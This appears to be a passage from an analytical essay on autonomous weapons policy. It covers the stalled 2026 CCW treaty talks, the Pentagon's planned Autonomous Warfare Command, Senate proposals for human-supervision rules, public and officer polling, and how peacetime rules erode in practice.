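States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that delegates instead gave its group of experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding until drafting is finished.

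The conference works by consensus, so a few of its 128 member states can block what most want. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The group wants a treaty, and the states it counted vary widely in their enthusiasm, but a majority does seem at least open to negotiating.

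Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

These positions are weak evidence of how fast governments think combat has become. According to Jurist, the main dispute was over whether existing law is adequate. A government could believe that people are too slow to stop missiles and still want a treaty that bans machines from hunting people. The American and Russian positions also protect those countries' freedom to build weapons for reasons other than speed.

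The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. An autonomous weapons treaty without those two countries would bind many governments that weren't planning to build such weapons, but it might still make the weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies.

### An American command for robots

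The Pentagon's schedule is shorter than that of the Geneva experts, who are still drafting. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Under a one-page memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to have an initial version of the command working by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

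A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authority. So the effort could go ahead in some form without the full command.

According to the memo, the command is to help build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", meaning that combat losses should cost the enemy more than they cost the United States. These aims apply to uncrewed machines in general, and a person could still operate most of them remotely. The plan is strong evidence that the Pentagon wants many more robots, but it doesn't settle which decisions they will make.

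Hegseth goes further in his speeches. In January he said the risks of the Pentagon adopting AI too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The fact that a gun crew has only five seconds to act doesn't justify cutting a year of testing to a month, and testing matters more if nobody will be able to correct the gun once it starts firing.

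### What the Senate committee proposed

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new robotics command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The same draft defence bill would also put rules for autonomous weapons into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) sets out the main requirements. Human operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

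The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its requirements would do little when an operator is too slow to intervene. For example, a switch that stops a gun meets the requirement for intervention even if the burst ends before the operator can reach the switch.

Record-keeping might achieve more. The committee wanted a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would at least give the Pentagon the near-miss figures that nobody publishes for Phalanx or Patriot. Those figures would be most useful if Congress and independent researchers could see them too.

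Testing is a weak point in the plan because the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check the weapons, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not passed a final bill by early December, so none of this was law yet.

Suppliers can try to set limits, but a company's refusal can delay a government only until another supplier agrees. Liang recounts that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded in February and March with unprecedented coercive measures against the company. Hegseth had already ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

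### What the public and officers tell pollsters

Public opinion has a legal role in this debate. The Martens clause, an old provision that *Additional Protocol I* repeats, protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Some campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate it because most people oppose them. Sparrow's argument about respect also relies on public hostility to these weapons.

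Polls that ask simple questions about autonomous weapons have found majorities opposed to them. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about fully autonomous weapons, and 55% opposed them while 26% were in favour. In the winter of 2020–21 the polling company Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It told them that the weapons, unlike existing drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about the weapons' use in war. Of the respondents, 61% opposed it and 21% supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents said that machines shouldn't be allowed to kill.

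The Ipsos question doesn't distinguish between a robot hunting people through a town and a ship's gun shooting at a missile, so respondents may have had different weapons in mind when they answered. The word "lethal" probably made them think of the first.

In a 2016 article in the journal Research & Politics, Horowitz tested how much context affects Americans' views on autonomous weapons. He ran two survey experiments that gave groups different information before asking their opinions. People were significantly more willing to develop the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops. The first result resembles the arms-race argument, and the second resembles the case for automatic defences.

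Much of the public's opposition to autonomous weapons depends on what the weapon is for, which is a problem for anyone who relies on public conscience to condemn all of them. But this doesn't show that the public would accept a machine that attacks people. Horowitz's respondents had reason to think of their own soldiers, and no one asked the civilians who would live near the weapon.

In a later study, published in Security Studies in 2024, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka reported that Americans' views also depended significantly on whether they believed autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. The three found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove opposition to the weapons. Many respondents' reasoning therefore seems to resemble the calculation of wrongful deaths, though researchers can tell survey respondents the error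 rate, which an army usually can't do.

Soldiers have more at stake than the public, and they don't seem uniformly keen on military AI. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy and reported that a significant majority would be unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. Paul Lushenko, an American officer, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they could support AI-enabled weapons more than they trusted them. An officer might want such a weapon because the enemy has one, yet doubt that it works.

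Cadets haven't commanded anyone in battle, and war-college students are mostly senior officers who will never operate a close-in gun. A survey of crews who have put a Phalanx or a Patriot in automatic mode would be more informative. Researchers could ask them how many seconds they think they need, and what they do when their judgment conflicts with what the screen shows.

### Rules written in peacetime

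Governments have abandoned stricter rules than these within hours of being attacked. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. On 7 December 1941, the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The rule had been inconvenient from the start, because a submarine that surfaces to help a ship's crew gives up its main protection. A rule that makes an autonomous weapon hold fire near civilians would face similar pressure once soldiers began to die because weapons held fire.

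A government can also keep a rule but change what it means in practice. Officials insisted that humans made every final decision on targets in Iran, which could be true whether an officer spent an hour on each target or a few seconds. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would also allow a wide range of practices. Rules of engagement determine much more about what happens in a given operation, and armies usually keep them secret.

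Even in peacetime, practice can fall short of policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned officials from 10 Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. NPR reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The office responsible for teaching those principles had filled three of its 10 posts.

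Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The principles were also guidance, which is easier to neglect than a directive. But if a team doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its software, it can't promise a commander that someone will notice when the software starts making mistakes.

Wartime practice can also be more cautious than the written rules. A captain may keep an automatic gun on standby because she doesn't trust it, even though the directive would let her switch it on. To know where armed forces draw the line, outsiders would need logs of when crews switched to automatic mode, what they faced, and how often they stopped the machine. The Pentagon must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, according to the Congressional Research Service,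 but a list of weapons wouldn't show how crews use them.
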